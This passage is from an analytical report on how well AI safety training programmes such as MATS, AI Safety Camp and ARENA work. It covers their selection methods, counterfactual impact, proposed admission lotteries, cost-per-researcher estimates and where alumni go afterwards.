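Some fellows reported drawbacks to attending MATS. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job. Another strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor by taking time away to do unrelated work. A third came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though they wondered whether this was useful to learn.

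### How far to trust these accounts

Alumni can reliably report what happened to them, such as whether they met a co-author at MATS or whether their mentor hired them. They know much less about what they would otherwise have done, and the American job seekers described earlier were poor at judging this.

The wording of the questions adds to the problem. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. The answer is also nearly true by definition for a paper written at MATS, because the fellow would not have started that project anywhere else, though they might have written a different paper. Nearly a quarter said that MATS had sped up a publication by at least a month, which suggests that some of this work would have appeared anyway.

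MATS has sometimes asked fellows more directly to compare the program with what they would otherwise have done that summer. In the survey by MATS Research, fellows rated the improvement in their technical skills, relative to that alternative, at 7.2 out of 10. This is a better question than whether their skills had improved, because nearly anyone improves after three months of full-time research, but fellows still had to guess how much they would have improved otherwise.

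Specific answers are more informative. One alumnus said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another said they would have spent more time learning to code, but would also have done some theoretical safety research later. MATS seems to have changed the first person's choice of career, but mostly just the order of the second person's work.

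The MATS stipend was $4,800 a month in 2023, but 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without it. Some could presumably afford to work unpaid, and might have found a way to do safety research without MATS. But they may also have been willing to come unpaid because they badly wanted a mentor and had no other way to get one.

### Organisations that alumni started

According to MATS, 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active, and alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in total. These may be the programme's most valuable results, because a founder creates jobs instead of filling one that somebody else might have taken. However, a new organisation also competes with others for funding and staff.

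Apollo Research, a technical alignment organisation in London, is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow in the winter of 2022–23. He writes on the MATS home page that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let them get to know each other and see one another's work before committing to anything. His account is more convincing than a general statement of gratitude because he describes how MATS helped. But Hobbhahn had already done a PhD in machine learning and worked independently on alignment, so he would very probably have stayed in research anyway. MATS's contribution was to help Apollo form, which a survey of who is still in research would not measure.

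Timaeus studies how AI systems develop during training. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, calls MATS the turning point that led him to become a safety researcher. He became interested in this subject at MATS, then helped organise two conferences from which the research agenda behind Timaeus emerged. Yet in the 2024 survey, the answer to a question about how much MATS had influenced the founding of Timaeus began "Very hard to say". The two answers are compatible, since it is easier to identify a turning point in one's own life than to say whether an organisation would have existed without it.

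Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have alone. He says he would otherwise have been studying an obscure mathematical theory because he liked the mathematics. If he is right, the programme also changed what he worked on.

MATS chose these testimonials for a page that recruits new fellows, and people whose organisations failed are unlikely to appear on it. Kidd told Haimes that alumni are "overdetermined to be great researchers", meaning they had several reasons to succeed. He thinks founders from MATS do well partly because leading researchers vouch for them to funders. Such a reference can get a good organisation started sooner, but it may also direct money away from equally good founders who haven't worked with anyone well known.

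### The missing comparison group

In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". It wants the analyst to estimate what an additional fellow or mentor contributes, and the standard it sets is counterfactual effect rather than the number of successful alumni. The salary is $140,000 to $185,000, less than 1% of the tens of millions of dollars MATS directs to research each year.

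Follow-up has also been short. Only about 157 people, roughly a quarter of all alumni, had finished by the summer of 2023, early enough for a three-year follow-up. MATS does not seem to have published a three-year rate for them. Nearly a third of the respondents in the 2025 survey's outcome table came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had barely finished or were still fellows.

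Rejected applicants are the natural comparison group. Kidd has written that many are very capable and some already have experience in AI safety, but they can't find anything better. He thinks without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope a mentor answered their emails. Some would probably succeed. He says he would prefer a capable independent team to do the analysis.

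MATS may be large enough for such a study without pooling results from other fellowships. *MATS fellow selection*, the overview page of the same unsigned analysis site, reports that MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 applicants on the waiting list. If later cohorts are similar and the true success rates are 80% and 65%, two cohorts would give a better than four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that evaluators can trace nearly everyone and that few people on the waiting list eventually get in. Mentors also ranked the fellows above those on the waiting list, so part of any difference would still come from selection.

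An evaluator could look up many of the rejected applicants now, before those cohorts finish, using the same public profiles that MATS uses to trace its alumni. The site's analysis used application records going back to the summer of 2024.

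## Can programmes tell who will become a good researcher?

MATS rejects about 19 of every 20 applicants. If its selectors can recognise future researchers, selection alone might explain much of its alumni's success. If they can't, many of the applicants they rejected would have done just as well as the fellows if admitted.

Selectors have to predict both how well an applicant will do and how much difference the programme will make. These predictions can favour different applicants. Someone with five published papers, for example, will probably do well but may not need the help. Even the first prediction is hard to check, because programmes see how their fellows turn out but rarely follow the applicants they reject.

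### Why a good test can look useless

Suppose ten people take an admissions test and a programme admits the four with the highest scores. The second row shows how good a researcher each of the ten would become if admitted, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later research rating | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

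Across all ten people, the test is an excellent guide, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). Among the four who got in, the correlation is exactly zero. An evaluator who saw only those four would call the test worthless, even though they average 8.5, compared with an expected 5.5 for four people picked at random.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and admission shrinks the spread of scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, then:

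correlation among those admitted = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.37 for a programme that admits the top 5% of scorers. A correlation of 0.5, which would be very good for an admissions test, then falls to 0.21 among those admitted. A study of 60 fellows would miss a correlation that small nearly two times in three.

Most selectors also consider several things at once, which distorts the results further. An applicant with a poor test score gets in only if she is impressive in some other way, so fellows with low scores tend to have other strengths. Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman, in *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, point out that studies of admitted students usually produce low correlations that are hard to interpret, and don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

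### What MATS's application records show

*MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis site mentioned in the previous section, uses MATS's internal records to study how well the programme's admissions work. For summer 2026, an AI language model graded applications against set criteria. For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score, giving half the weight to research skills. Applicants who scored well could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

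The summer 2026 cohort had no results yet, so the analysis used earlier ones, MATS 7.0 to 9.0. Mentors had rated those fellows on their skill in their field, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission.

| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one | Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by the application |
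|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

A predictor no better than chance would score 50% in the second column. The coding test therefore predicted who got in, but fellows with high scores impressed their mentors no more than the others did. The first result is unsurprising, because reviewers probably looked at the scores when deciding. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the site's page on the test, treats the second as significant evidence against using the scores in selection.

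The second half covers only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, and the analysis did not correct for restriction of range. The average correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.14. Applicants also seem to have made up for weak coding with other strengths. In all three cohorts, better coders got lower ratings for commitment to the mission, as we would expect if MATS admitted some people for their coding and others for their commitment.

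As a rough correction, if the selectors' overall judgement had a correlation of 0.5 with both the coding score and later ratings, the correlation of −0.09 among fellows would correspond to about +0.13 among all applicants. The test may therefore have some weak predictive value, but perhaps not enough to justify the time applicants spend on it.

The last column comes from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which combined the coding score with education, experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publications. It reports that these explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, although two of its three figures are higher. The figures are also inflated. With only 55 fellows and nine predictors, which seems to be the number used for cohort 9.0, random numbers would "explain" about 17% of the variation. A standard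 correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. Restriction of range has the opposite effect, so the application may predict ratings better than this across the whole applicant pool.

The page concludes that selectors can at best identify the weakest applicants, and that finely ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This is plausible, but the analysis did not test the mentors' own rankings, which decide who gets an offer. MATS could use its existing records to compare those rankings with later ratings.

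### Ratings are not careers

Mentors' ratings are a questionable measure of success. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, that share would be little more than 25%. The site attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them highly on everything. Some fellows may also be good at everything. But reviewers separately scored the fellows' research plans, and those scores agreed only weakly with the mentors' ratings. If the ratings mostly reflect a mentor's general impression, no application form could predict them very well.

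Ratings are also a poor way to tell whether selection is improving. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it chose people. But someone at MATS writes in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently risen. Both could be right if they refer to different ratings or years. Mentors may also compare fellows with those they supervised before, so the average could stay flat even if later cohorts were stronger.

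Publications are closer to a career outcome. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records helped predict who would publish after MATS. But it tested its predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them, which exaggerates their accuracy.

The only career data in the analysis came from the opt-in survey with the apparent coding errors, which isn't reliable. The site has no information on who did the analysis or whether anyone checked it. One of its notes describes a problem as "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI tool did at least some of the work. The results are a reason for MATS to do a proper study, but not a sound basis for redesigning admissions.

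### Predicting commitment

Some programmes try to predict who will stay involved rather than who will do the best work. The effective altruism group at Yale University ran a selective fellowship for students interested in the movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The fellowship was a discussion course and did not train students in research. The organisers noticed that a few people they had barely accepted had become very involved, so they checked their predictions for four cohorts from 2019 and 2020.

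Yale EA's interviewers scored each fellowship applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The organisers then ranked the fellows by what they did afterwards, from dropping out to becoming president of the group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 between this ranking and the ranking by interview score.

Commenters on the post objected that restriction of range could explain this. One noted that taller professional basketball players are not paid much more than shorter ones, but teams are still right to recruit tall people. The organisers replied that they had accepted most of the 22 people they interviewed in their two spring rounds, so the range was not very narrow. This weakens the objection, but each cohort had only about 15 fellows. The average of the four correlations is −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.28,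 so the scores could still have had some value.

The organisers could not learn much from the people they had rejected. They knew of only about three who later became involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The fellowship may have led to their involvement, or rejection may have discouraged other applicants. The organisers decided that the interviews were not worthwhile, and that autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed.

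The small Washington University programme described earlier seems to have had more success. PhD entry rose from 27% to 59% as the organisers added questions about commitment. But Whittington and colleagues counted the questions and did not analyse the answers. Everyone who applied in the same year saw the same questions, so the study can't show that applicants who sounded more committed were more likely to start a PhD. PhD entry also fell back to its earlier level in 2013, when the number of questions peaked. The organisers had also added practice interviews and made their teaching more consistent, and either change could have raised PhD entry.

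The share of participants who went into medicine and other professions fell from 22% to 5%, which suggests that the selectors got better at identifying applicants headed for those careers. This is easier than recognising research talent, because many applicants already know which degree they want and will say so if asked.

### Two medical schools that admitted people they had rejected

In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students from among the applicants it had already rejected. The school had rejected them largely because of interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever he or she liked. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, the 50 did not differ meaningfully from the other students in drop-out rates, academic or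 clinical performance, or honours.

This is better evidence than a correlation among admitted students, because it shows how rejected applicants did. The 50 were also still available late in the season, so other schools may have passed over many of them too. But the comparison was small. The school, now called McGovern Medical School, says that classes of 200 were normal by 1979. Comparing 50 students with the other 150 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.46 standard deviations or more, roughly the gap between an average student and one at the 68th percentile. Small differences in ability might also matter more in research than in medical school, which trains students to a common standard and has few dropouts.

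Dana and colleagues ran their own experiments to find out why people trust such interviews. In the first, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's grades for one term and those of a student they had not met. They knew both students' earlier grades, which had a correlation of 0.65 with the grades they were predicting. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.61 for the students they had not met, but only 0.31 for those they had interviewed.

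Some of the interviewees secretly gave random answers for the second half of the interview, using a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. Their interviewers felt they had learned just as much. In a second experiment, interviews did not clearly make predictions worse. Still, an interviewer's confidence is evidently a poor sign of accuracy, and the NIH officials who interviewed young doctors during the draft may have had the same problem.

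A larger comparison comes from the Netherlands, where medical applicants who failed a school's selection procedure automatically entered a lottery weighted in favour of those with better school grades. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) followed students who started at one Amsterdam medical school between 2006 and 2009. The school selected applicants in two steps, first reviewing their activities and motivation and then giving them a set of tests.

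| How students got in | Number | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64% | 82% | 7.5% |
| Rejected after the first step, then won the lottery | 169 | 57% | 80% | 8.3% |
| Rejected after the tests, then won the lottery | 57 | 51% | 79% | 3.5% |
| Entered only the lottery | 366 | 52% | 74% | 9.3% |

The rejected students did not do significantly worse than the selected ones on any measure. Selected students were 13 points more likely to finish on time than those who failed the tests, a large enough gap that selection may have had some value. But the gap had nearly disappeared a year later, and the rejected students were no more likely to drop out.

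Students who had entered only the lottery were clearly less likely to finish on time than those who were selected. Applying for selection took effort, which may have deterred less motivated students. A fellowship that replaced its application with a simple draw could lose this benefit, so it would do better to keep the application and hold a lottery among strong applicants.

### A lottery near the cut-off

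If selectors are close to guessing when they choose between similar applicants, a programme could pick among them at random. This would create a small randomised trial of the programme.

Comparing fellows with people on the waiting list would be weaker evidence, because selectors can pick up things that an evaluator can't see. At California State University, Long Beach, for example, professors chose third- and fourth-year students for research training without seeing a separate survey of the applicants. *A comparison of applicant and accepted student characteristics to research training programs* found that the accepted students had still expressed more interest in science in that survey.

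MATS could run a lottery without putting its strongest applicants at risk. In a round like summer 2026, with about 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list, it could give 60 places to the highest-ranked applicants, then draw lots for the other 60 among the next 123. Two rounds would produce 120 winners and about as many losers. If half of the losers were still in the field at follow-up, the smallest effect that the study would detect four times in five would be:

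2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points

| Rounds | People in each group | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 26 points |
| 2 | 120 | 18 points |
| 4 | 240 | 13 points |
| 8 | 480 | 9 points |

Two rounds would be just about enough to detect an effect of 17 points, the estimate for NIH's training of young doctors. Detecting an effect of 9 points, which Hurtado and colleagues found for undergraduate programmes, would take eight rounds, or nearly three years at MATS's new pace, unless several fellowships pooled their results.

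Some winners will decline, and some losers will reapply successfully or join a similar fellowship. If 90% of winners take part and 20% of losers join MATS or something equally good, the lottery changes participation by only 70 percentage points. Two rounds would then reliably detect an effect on those who take part only if it were at least about 26 points (18 / 0.7). Evaluators should also record what training the losers found.

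How many good researchers the field would lose depends on how accurate the mentors' rankings are. In each round, about 31 of the 60 people who would otherwise get the last offers would lose their places to people from the waiting list. If those 31 were 5 percentage points more likely than their replacements to become good researchers, the field would lose about 1.5 good researchers per round. If the rankings near the cut-off are guesswork, it would lose none.

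As with any comparison near a cut-off, the result might not hold for the strongest fellows. They might gain more because they can make better use of a good mentor, or less because they would have succeeded anyway. The lottery also wouldn't show whether the application score works across the whole pool, since everyone in the draw would have scored well. To test that, a programme would have to admit some low-scoring applicants at random, as one commenter suggested to the Yale organisers. That would have a much bigger downside, because some of those applicants would probably struggle.

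### Objections to a lottery

If selectors can't tell two applicants apart, drawing lots is at least as fair as choosing the one who interviewed better on the day. This doesn't hold if the selectors do know who is better, so they should put people in the draw only if they would be content to admit any of them. A lottery would not reduce the number of places, but many applicants would still dislike having chance decide something so important to their careers. Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply, and agree to be followed up whether they win or lose.

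Mentors may object more strongly, since they would spend months working with whoever is drawn. Each mentor also looks for different skills, so a single ranking of all applicants would not suit them. A mentor with two places could instead name four acceptable people and draw two by lot, or pick one person outright and draw lots for the other place. Mentors who refuse could keep choosing their own fellows, but the result would then apply only to fellows of the mentors who agreed.

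Organisers may also worry about rejecting someone brilliant, but they already run that risk. The lottery for the high-school science programmes guaranteed the top-ranked applicants a place on one of them. Yale's organisers promised some applicants a place in a later cohort if they applied again, and several accepted. A research fellowship could make the same promise to people who lose the draw, but they could serve as a comparison group only until they started. With a one-year wait, the comparison would show whether the fellowship gets people into research sooner, but not whether it keeps them there.

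Telling people that they narrowly missed a place could also change what they do. Someone who learns that MATS considered her good enough may apply for other research jobs with more confidence, or mention it to employers. The lottery would then compare fellows with people who had received that encouragement, and so understate the fellowship's effect relative to an ordinary rejection. Organisers could limit this by sending all unsuccessful applicants the same letter, but those who lost the draw might reasonably want to know how close they came.

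## AI Safety Camp and ARENA: shorter programmes and cost estimates

AI Safety Camp and ARENA take much less of a participant's time than MATS and pay most participants little or nothing. They are therefore cheaper to run, but may not cost less per researcher they add to the field. The camp's organisers commissioned an estimate of how many researchers it had added, and at what cost.

### A part-time camp and a five-week course

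AI Safety Camp runs online for three months. According to its invitation for the 2026 edition, anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to lead a team, and leads choose their own members from the applicants. Teams that year worked for 14 weeks and met weekly. The organisers expected about 10 hours a week from each member, or about 140 hours in total, which equals three and a half weeks of full-time work. They listed 27 projects, not all of which were research. For example, the call for team members includes a plan for a YouTube channel of short videos.

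ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to a shared office in London for four to five weeks. They mostly work in pairs on programming exercises. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, they spend a week on how language models work internally, one on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), one on testing models for dangerous abilities, and one on a small project. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026. It pays for travel, housing and food but offers no stipend. Because it spends most of the programme teaching skills, ARENA is closer to the doctoral boot camps than to a research fellowship.

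### Arb's estimate for the camp

Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a research firm, estimated in January 2024 that 5 to 10% of AI Safety Camp's participants became AI safety researchers because of it. They began with a survey of people from every camp, which drew 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. With so few replies, the true share could be from about 7% to 36%, even if the people who replied were typical. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the share would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

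Holton and Yagudin therefore relied mainly on public information about 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and judged that the remaining eight had plausibly changed course because of the camp. That is 7.9% of the 101, with a margin of error from about 4% to 15%.

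The evaluation had no comparison group. Everyone who joined was already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight who published would presumably have done so anyway. One publication is also a low bar for calling someone a researcher. On the other hand, the method would not count an experienced machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp.

Arb also had several conflicts of interest, which it and the organisers disclosed. The organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the study. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and organisers could comment before publication. Leech was also one of the four or five survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (Arb gives both counts). These conflicts matter because deciding which 8 of the 21 to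 count took a lot of judgement, but they don't show that the estimate is biased.

Holton and Yagudin estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000. If five to ten participants (5–10%) became new researchers, each would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Their middle estimates are $12,000 (the small budget at 5%) and $30,000 (the large budget at 10%). The table repeats the calculation for the other rates their data could support.

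| Share who became researchers because of the camp | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (all 21 who began publishing) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 2.5% | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| 1.6% (survey, counting non-respondents as zero) | $37,000 | $187,000 |

If the true rate is half what they assumed, every cost doubles, and the middle range becomes $24,000 to $60,000. The rate would be that low if they were wrong about just four of the eight people they counted.

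The budgets also exclude participants' unpaid time, which makes up most of the work. If 100 participants each contribute 140 hours, their time would be worth $280,000 even at $20 an hour, nearly five times the smaller budget. This time isn't simply a cost, because participants chose to spend it this way and some of it produced useful research. But a programme that pays its participants will look worse on budget-based estimates even if it uses the same resources.

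### Newer figures for the camp

The camp's budgets are public, but nobody seems to have published a more recent estimate of its cost per extra researcher. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen told donors that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects in 2026, and $300,000 would pay for 40 projects with stipends. The page shows $45,115 raised. If that had covered a camp of 100 people, and 5 to 10% still became researchers because of it, each extra researcher would have cost about $4,500 to $9,000. The camp has other donors, so the true cost was probably higher.

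The old conversion rate may also be too high for today. In its funding case for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp acknowledges that it is no longer the only programme training newcomers, so it probably adds fewer people than it used to. If the rate had fallen to 2%, the same $45,115 would have worked out to about $23,000 per extra researcher.

TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* also describes its first cohort, who trained part-time for 14 weeks alongside their jobs or studies, as cost-effective. Part-time training avoids the cost of housing people, but that saving doesn't establish the cost per extra researcher.

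### When several programmes claim the same person

In response to Arb's estimate, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that some people attend the camp and then MATS, which makes it hard to divide the credit between the two programmes. He suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part. Holton agreed that MATS is a next step for many camp participants and that the two programmes' costs per researcher are not cleanly comparable. Another commenter described starting at the camp, taking an introductory course in AI safety, attending two rounds of MATS and then living on a research grant. The camp, the course, MATS and the grant's funder could each reasonably count this person as a success.

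Suppose someone will become a researcher only if she attends both the camp and a later fellowship, because she would never apply to the fellowship without the camp and would give up without the fellowship. Each programme then has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, but adding the two effects counts her twice. If the camp spent $20,000 on her and the fellowship $100,000, a funder who paid for both got one researcher for $120,000.

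The opposite can also happen. If either programme alone would have been enough for her to become a researcher, removing one would change nothing. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though she would not be a researcher if she had attended neither.

Kidd mentioned the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit in game theory. It averages what each programme adds over every order in which the two could have started. In the first example, whichever comes second adds the researcher, so each gets half. In the second example, each also gets half, because whichever comes first adds her. The shares always sum to one person, so they are suitable for adding up a whole field's results. But a funder deciding whether to close the camp while the fellowship continues should use the counterfactual effect, since that is what would be lost.

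One of the camp's organisers rejected the idea of a pipeline altogether. She said that participants arrive at all stages, and that one person who had led a project the year before had now joined someone else's as a team member. This makes Kidd's proposal to assign each programme its own stage harder to carry out, but the double counting remains. Evaluators could reduce it by recording every programme a person attended and asking what they would have done without each one.

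Kidd also objected to Arb's comparison of the cost of creating a researcher (about $40,000 by Arb's estimate in that part of the analysis) with the roughly $80,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, spent on supporting an existing one. A new researcher usually needs a salary as well, so on those figures the first year of work from someone the camp had added would cost about $120,000, unless an employer outside the charitable sector paid the salary.

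### Where ARENA's participants go

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of the course, so its figures describe their immediate plans. In the fourth round, in autumn 2024, four of the 33 had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, and 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to, as ARENA reported. Later rounds had similar results:

| Round | Participants | Confirmed full-time safety positions | Already held before the course? | Seeking one, or planning to |
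|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 4 | Not stated | 24 |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 8 | Most | 19 |
| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 4 | Not stated | 23 |
| 7.0 (early 2026) | 29 | None reported | – | 28 |
| 8.0 (summer 2026) | 26 | 6 | All | 19 |

The fourth column makes a big difference. ARENA explained that most of the eight people in the fifth round already had their offers before the programme and came to prepare for the work. In the eighth round, all six already had offers. A commenter on the fourth round's results wondered how four people had completed hiring processes in a few weeks. The later rounds suggest that some of them may also have had offers beforehand.

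ARENA reports a few more direct effects. It says one participant in the seventh round and two in the eighth were being considered for jobs because they had taken the course. It calls the latter two "counterfactual placements", but neither had been hired yet. ARENA would need to follow up a year or two later to learn how many of the others found jobs. The eighth round had 571 applicants, so ARENA could easily find applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with participants.

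Participants report learning a lot. In ARENA's eighth round, their average rating of their own skill in reinforcement learning rose from 3 to 6 out of 10. They estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, which suggests that attending saved them about five weeks, though these figures are only self-assessments. One participant thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than faster learning. This could matter a great deal, because ARENA's materials are free online and many people who start them alone presumably never finish.

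### Is ARENA a cheap way to test one's fit?

Two participants in ARENA's fourth round became less sure that AI safety was the right field for them. ARENA counted this as a benefit because they had tested their fit at a comparatively low cost. A commenter objected that five weeks with all expenses paid is expensive compared with a hackathon, and asked how much the course had cost.

ARENA replied that it is among the most cost-effective technical programmes because it selects strictly, pays no stipends and teaches far more than a hackathon could. It also argued that losing two of 33 people was a low rate. It did not give a total cost, but another commenter found a grant of £245,895. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists the grant as about $318,000, awarded in July 2024 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

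If the grant paid for the fourth round alone, it came to about $9,600 per participant and $80,000 for each of the four people with jobs. Some of those four would have been hired anyway, and some of the other 29 may have found jobs later because of the course. The cost per extra researcher could therefore be higher or lower. To match the camp's $30,000, ARENA would need about 32% of its participants to become researchers because of the course.

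The commenter has the better argument about testing fit. A test is useful when it changes what people do, and ARENA mainly admits people who are already fairly sure. Participants in the fourth round rated their confidence that AI safety was right for them at 7.7 out of 10 before the course and 8.2 after it. Someone who is unsure could try a few of the free exercises at home over a weekend. The course may well be worth its cost for other reasons, such as the skills it teaches and the people participants meet.

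### Quality-adjusted research years

Estimates of cost per researcher give equal weight to everyone who enters the field. Suppose one programme spends $200,000 and adds ten researchers who each stay for two years, while another spends the same and adds three who each stay for ten. The first costs $20,000 per researcher and the second about $67,000, but the second produces 30 years of research instead of 20. Counting only new researchers also leaves out the benefit of helping someone start sooner, which MATS believes accounts for much of its effect.

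The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) tries to solve this with the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant, the model calculates:

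research years = role × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A programme's benefit is the amount of safety research done with the programme minus the amount done without it. In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 scientists, each of whom becomes 1% likely to spend a 60-year career on robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The expected benefit is 0.6 research years per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

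The answer depends heavily on the weights. An hour of a professor's work counts as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's as 0.1, so a professor's hour counts as much as 100 hours of an engineer's. ARENA, which set out to train research engineers, would do badly by this standard. Research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model, counts as ten times as relevant as research on robustness.

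Some of the results are hard to believe. In the model, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 29,000 research years per million dollars, compared with 35 for funding a PhD student to work on trojans. The event scores so high because the Center assumed it would very slightly shift what attendees worked on for years afterwards. The Center based such assumptions on practitioners' guesses, which it then adjusted, and it concedes that this method is not robust. It calls the analysis a starting point for discussion.

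Holton converted his estimate for the camp into the same unit and got 333 research years per million dollars, assuming $30,000 per researcher and ten research years each. A commenter pointed out that the Center gives engineers little weight and discounts future work by 20% a year, which reduces ten years to about 4.5. Holton then applied the discount, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the rest, which lowered his estimate to about 75 research years per million dollars. He added that a three-year delay before they started would halve that figure again.

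The estimate had fallen from 333 to below 40 with no change in how many people the camp added or what it spent. Evaluators could avoid much of this guesswork by reporting how many years alumni spend in full-time safety work, and in what roles. Each funder could then apply its own weights.

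## Whether AI safety can employ and supervise the people it trains

Nobody yet publishes how many years AI safety fellows spend in full-time safety work. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives the broadest snapshot. Christopher Clay used LinkedIn to look up 647 people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. About 80% were working in AI safety. That is close to the share MATS reports for its own alumni, who made up a third of Clay's sample.

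Clay produced the 80% figure quickly and judged by eye which jobs counted as AI safety. He could include only people who listed the fellowship on their profiles, and those who have left the field have less reason to list it. Some of the 647 people included were still fellows. If they made up a fifth of the sample and Clay counted them all as working in AI safety, the rate among people who had finished would be 75%. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the true rate is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower for short or remote programmes.

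### Taking a second fellowship

| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15% | 7% |
| GovAI | 118 | 13% | 10% |
| ERA | 84 | 10% | 20% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 18% | 19% |
| All nine | 647 | 12% | 11% |

About 30% of ERA fellows and 32% of Talos fellows had done another fellowship at some point, but only about 20% of each group did one afterwards. The 11% figure for all nine programmes is probably too low because it includes people who were still fellows and had not had time to start another.

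A commenter on Clay's post saw nothing wrong with this. A fellowship pays for someone to change careers under a mentor's guidance, and some people need six months rather than three. Employers may also need longer to judge fellows. Hiring managers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. The table partly fits this explanation, because people more often did another fellowship before MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, than after it.

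But someone who can't find a job also has a good reason to take another paid fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher with a PhD who had already completed two technical safety fellowships, one of them MATS. That person may have wanted to change topic, but probably did not need more introductory research training.

Clay's data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't show who had looked for a job in between. Programmes could ask their alumni whether they had. They should also stop counting another fellowship as a job. Pivotal, for example, includes Anthropic's fellowship in its list of places where alumni have gone on to work. If every programme counted fellowships this way, success rates could stay high while people moved from one fellowship to the next.

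### Fellows, jobs and mentors in 2026

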